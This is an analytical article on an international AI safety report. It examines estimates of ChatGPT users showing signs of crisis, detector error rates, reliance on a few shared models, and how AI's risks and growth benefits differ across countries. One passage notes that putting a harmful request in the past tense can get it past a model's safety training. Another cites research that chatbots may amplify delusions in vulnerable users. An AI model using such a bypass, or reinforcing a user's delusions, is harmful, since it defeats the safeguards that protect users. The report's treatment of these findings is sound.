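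A bigger problem is that software has to pick out these users, and it makes mistakes in both directions. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Here are two invented detectors, each applied to a million users:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Users really in crisis | 500 | 1,000 |
| Of those, flagged | 400 | 600 |
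| Other users flagged by mistake | 300 | 100 |
| All flagged users | 700 (0.07%) | 700 (0.07%) |
| Users really in crisis, scaled up to 700 million | 350,000 | 700,000 |

Both detectors report 0.07%, but the true number is twice as high in the second case. Detector A wrongly flags only 0.03% of the users who are fine, yet those mistakes make up three sevenths of its total. OpenAI's post doesn't give its real system's error rates or say whether the published figures correct for them. It warns that the estimates "may change materially" as the company's methods improve.

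The rate also applies to a single week, so the total over a year can't be calculated from it. That total must be somewhere between 490,000, if the same people showed signs every week, and about 25 million, if different people did each week.

Applying the rate to 1.2 billion users also assumes that people who joined after October 2025 resemble those who were already users. If the 400 million newer users show signs of psychosis or mania half as often as the earlier ones, the total is 700,000 instead of 840,000. If they show them twice as often, it is 1.12 million. OpenAI could measure the rate again, but it cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with the old ones, so it might still be unclear whether the rate had changed.

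### From signs of a crisis to harm

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Some people have psychotic symptoms in any given week, so a product used by hundreds of millions will have some of them as users even if it has no effect on them. To find out whether chatbots increase the number of people with these symptoms, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them, or follow the same people over time.

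Bengio and colleagues write that systematic studies are lacking and that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health issue. But they cite research suggesting that chatbots may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable, and that such people tend to use AI more heavily. They also cite evidence that chatbots designed for mental health care can bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression. Some of the 490,000 may therefore have benefited from talking to a chatbot, although ChatGPT isn't designed for mental health care.

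Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a newer study that starts from patients instead of users. At one large medical centre, 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company that looked only for users with a past diagnosis of psychosis would miss most of the people at risk. But first episodes also happen to people who have never used a chatbot, so the 61% doesn't show that AI brought on these episodes.

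A full estimate of harm would need two more steps than the report's calculation has:

people harmed = users × share in crisis × share who get a bad reply × share of those whom the reply makes worse

The 490,000 is the product of the first two terms. Nobody has a good figure for the last. On the third, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, compared with the version from August 2025. If that improvement lasted and nothing else changed, the number of bad replies at 1.2 billion users would be

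(1.2 billion ÷ 700 million) × 35% = 60%

of what it was at 700 million before the update. So the number of people in crisis who use ChatGPT could have risen by 71% while the number of bad replies fell by 40%. The 65% is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and the clinicians it hired to judge replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, a growing user count doesn't have to mean growing harm.

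Some of the report's other concerns depend on how heavily people use AI, so the total number of users is the wrong basis for estimating them. In one clinical study it cites, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. Asking AI one question a week would not be expected to have that effect. Emotional dependence is also associated with heavy use. Estimates of these harms should start from the number of people who use AI for hours a day, which is much smaller than the number of weekly users and less well measured.

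### Many users, few models

Adoption can also raise risk by making many people depend on the same few models. According to Section 3.1 of the report, applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China. A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it.

Researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safety training. If a model has that weakness, a tutoring app and a bank's help desk that both run on it may have it too, unless their makers have added their own filters. When OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, it also said its models reach more than two million businesses, the Canadian broadcaster CTV News reported.

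Dependence on one model can make each failure larger without raising the average amount of harm. If a billion people all use one model, and it has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, an average of 10 million people a year are affected. If the same people are divided equally among ten models, each with its own 1% chance, the average is still 10 million. The chance of a fault somewhere rises to almost 10%, but each fault reaches 100 million people instead of a billion. A hospital whose model fails can also switch to another, which it couldn't do if there were only one.

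That advantage disappears if the ten models fail together. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models come to process information in similar ways, so they may also share weaknesses. The report's own evidence on concentration is weaker. Of the "notable" models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, but these shares are little guide to how many people or firms rely on each model.

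Section 3.1 describes the few leading models as "cumulatively impacting billions of users", while the beginning of the report gives a figure of "at least 700 million". These could both be right if the billions include people who use a service that runs on AI, such as a bank's, without ever opening a chatbot, or if people are counted once for each service they use.

Some problems are easier to fix when many people use the same model. OpenAI's update changed ChatGPT's default model, so users didn't have to install anything. Fixes are harder for businesses that have built their own products on a model because, as the report notes, changing the model can disrupt their operations.

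### Where fewer people use AI

The report's Introduction cautions that risks may appear differently across countries because of differences in adoption, infrastructure and institutions. It doesn't explain how, but other chapters contain much of the information needed to work this out.

Low use limits some harms. Microsoft estimates that in the first half of 2025, AI use was about nine times as common among working-age people in the United Arab Emirates as in the group of East African countries that includes Ethiopia. If users in both places were equally likely to be in crisis, the Emirates would have about nine times as many users in crisis per million working-age people. But the risk to each user may differ. Safeguards sometimes fail when people write in a language that was rare in a model's training data, and advice to see a professional helps little where there are hardly any. If a conversation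 in East Africa were three times as likely to go badly, the difference in harm per million people would be threefold rather than ninefold.

Other harms fall on people whether they use AI or not. A scammer can clone a voice and phone someone who has never used AI. In one study the report cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent. That percentage is rightly based on all respondents, since victims don't have to be AI users. Adoption rates are a poor guide to such harms because one offender can target thousands of people, possibly from another country.

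People can lose jobs in the same indirect way. Bengio and colleagues note that cheap automation could reduce rich countries' incentive to send service work abroad. A call centre in a country with little AI use could close because its foreign clients had adopted AI.

### Who benefits

People who don't use AI also miss its benefits, and the report expects richer countries to gain sooner. It cites a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, for the estimate that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries. (The abstract has "more than double", while the paper's introduction has "up to twice".)

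For this simulation, the researchers combined three measures for each country: how much of its work AI could affect, how ready its institutions and workforce are, and how easily it can get the technology. They cite estimates that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. They converted the combined result into a productivity gain and fed it into a model of the world economy. In the simulation, AI raised world output over ten years by 1.3% in a cautious scenario and by nearly 4% in an optimistic one. For the United States, the figures were 1.9% and 5.6%.

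"More than double" refers to the extra growth from AI, which is a modest part of total growth. Suppose a rich country starts out 20 times as rich as a poor one, and over ten years AI adds 4% to the rich country's income and 2% to the poor country's. Other things being equal, the rich country ends up about 20.4 times as rich, so most of the gap was there before AI.

Cerutti and colleagues also list what their model leaves out, including unemployment and the organisational difficulty of putting AI to work. Their paper came out in April 2025, seven months before Microsoft's country estimates, and relies on assumptions about how adoption will proceed. Microsoft's figures on unequal use and the IMF's on unequal growth are therefore separate evidence and don't confirm each other.

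Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the short run in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, using data on 56 economies and 16 industries. They expect generative AI to help advanced economies more than emerging ones for similar reasons, such as how much of an economy consists of knowledge work. A country with many farmers and few accountants would gain less at first, even if all its farmers had access to generative AI.

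Access to AI also affects how much it changes a country's growth. When Cerutti and colleagues assumed that poorer countries would have trouble getting AI technology, they estimated that the effect on growth would be more than three times as large in the United States as in low-income countries. Better preparation in the poorer countries narrowed the differences but didn't remove them.

In one of the report's forewords, "Enabling equitable access to AI for all", India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. This idea of safety is broader than the report's own focus on emerging risks, and an adoption rate can't measure all the access Vaishnaw describes. Somebody in Delhi could use ChatGPT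 on a phone even if India owned no data centres, but an Indian company could not train its own model.

Vaishnaw also asks for "responsible openness" of AI models. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and adapt it. The report finds that this particularly helps those with few resources, but that a published model can't be recalled and its safeguards are easier to remove. The scammer with the cloned voice can therefore also use a version that a clinic adapts to its local language.
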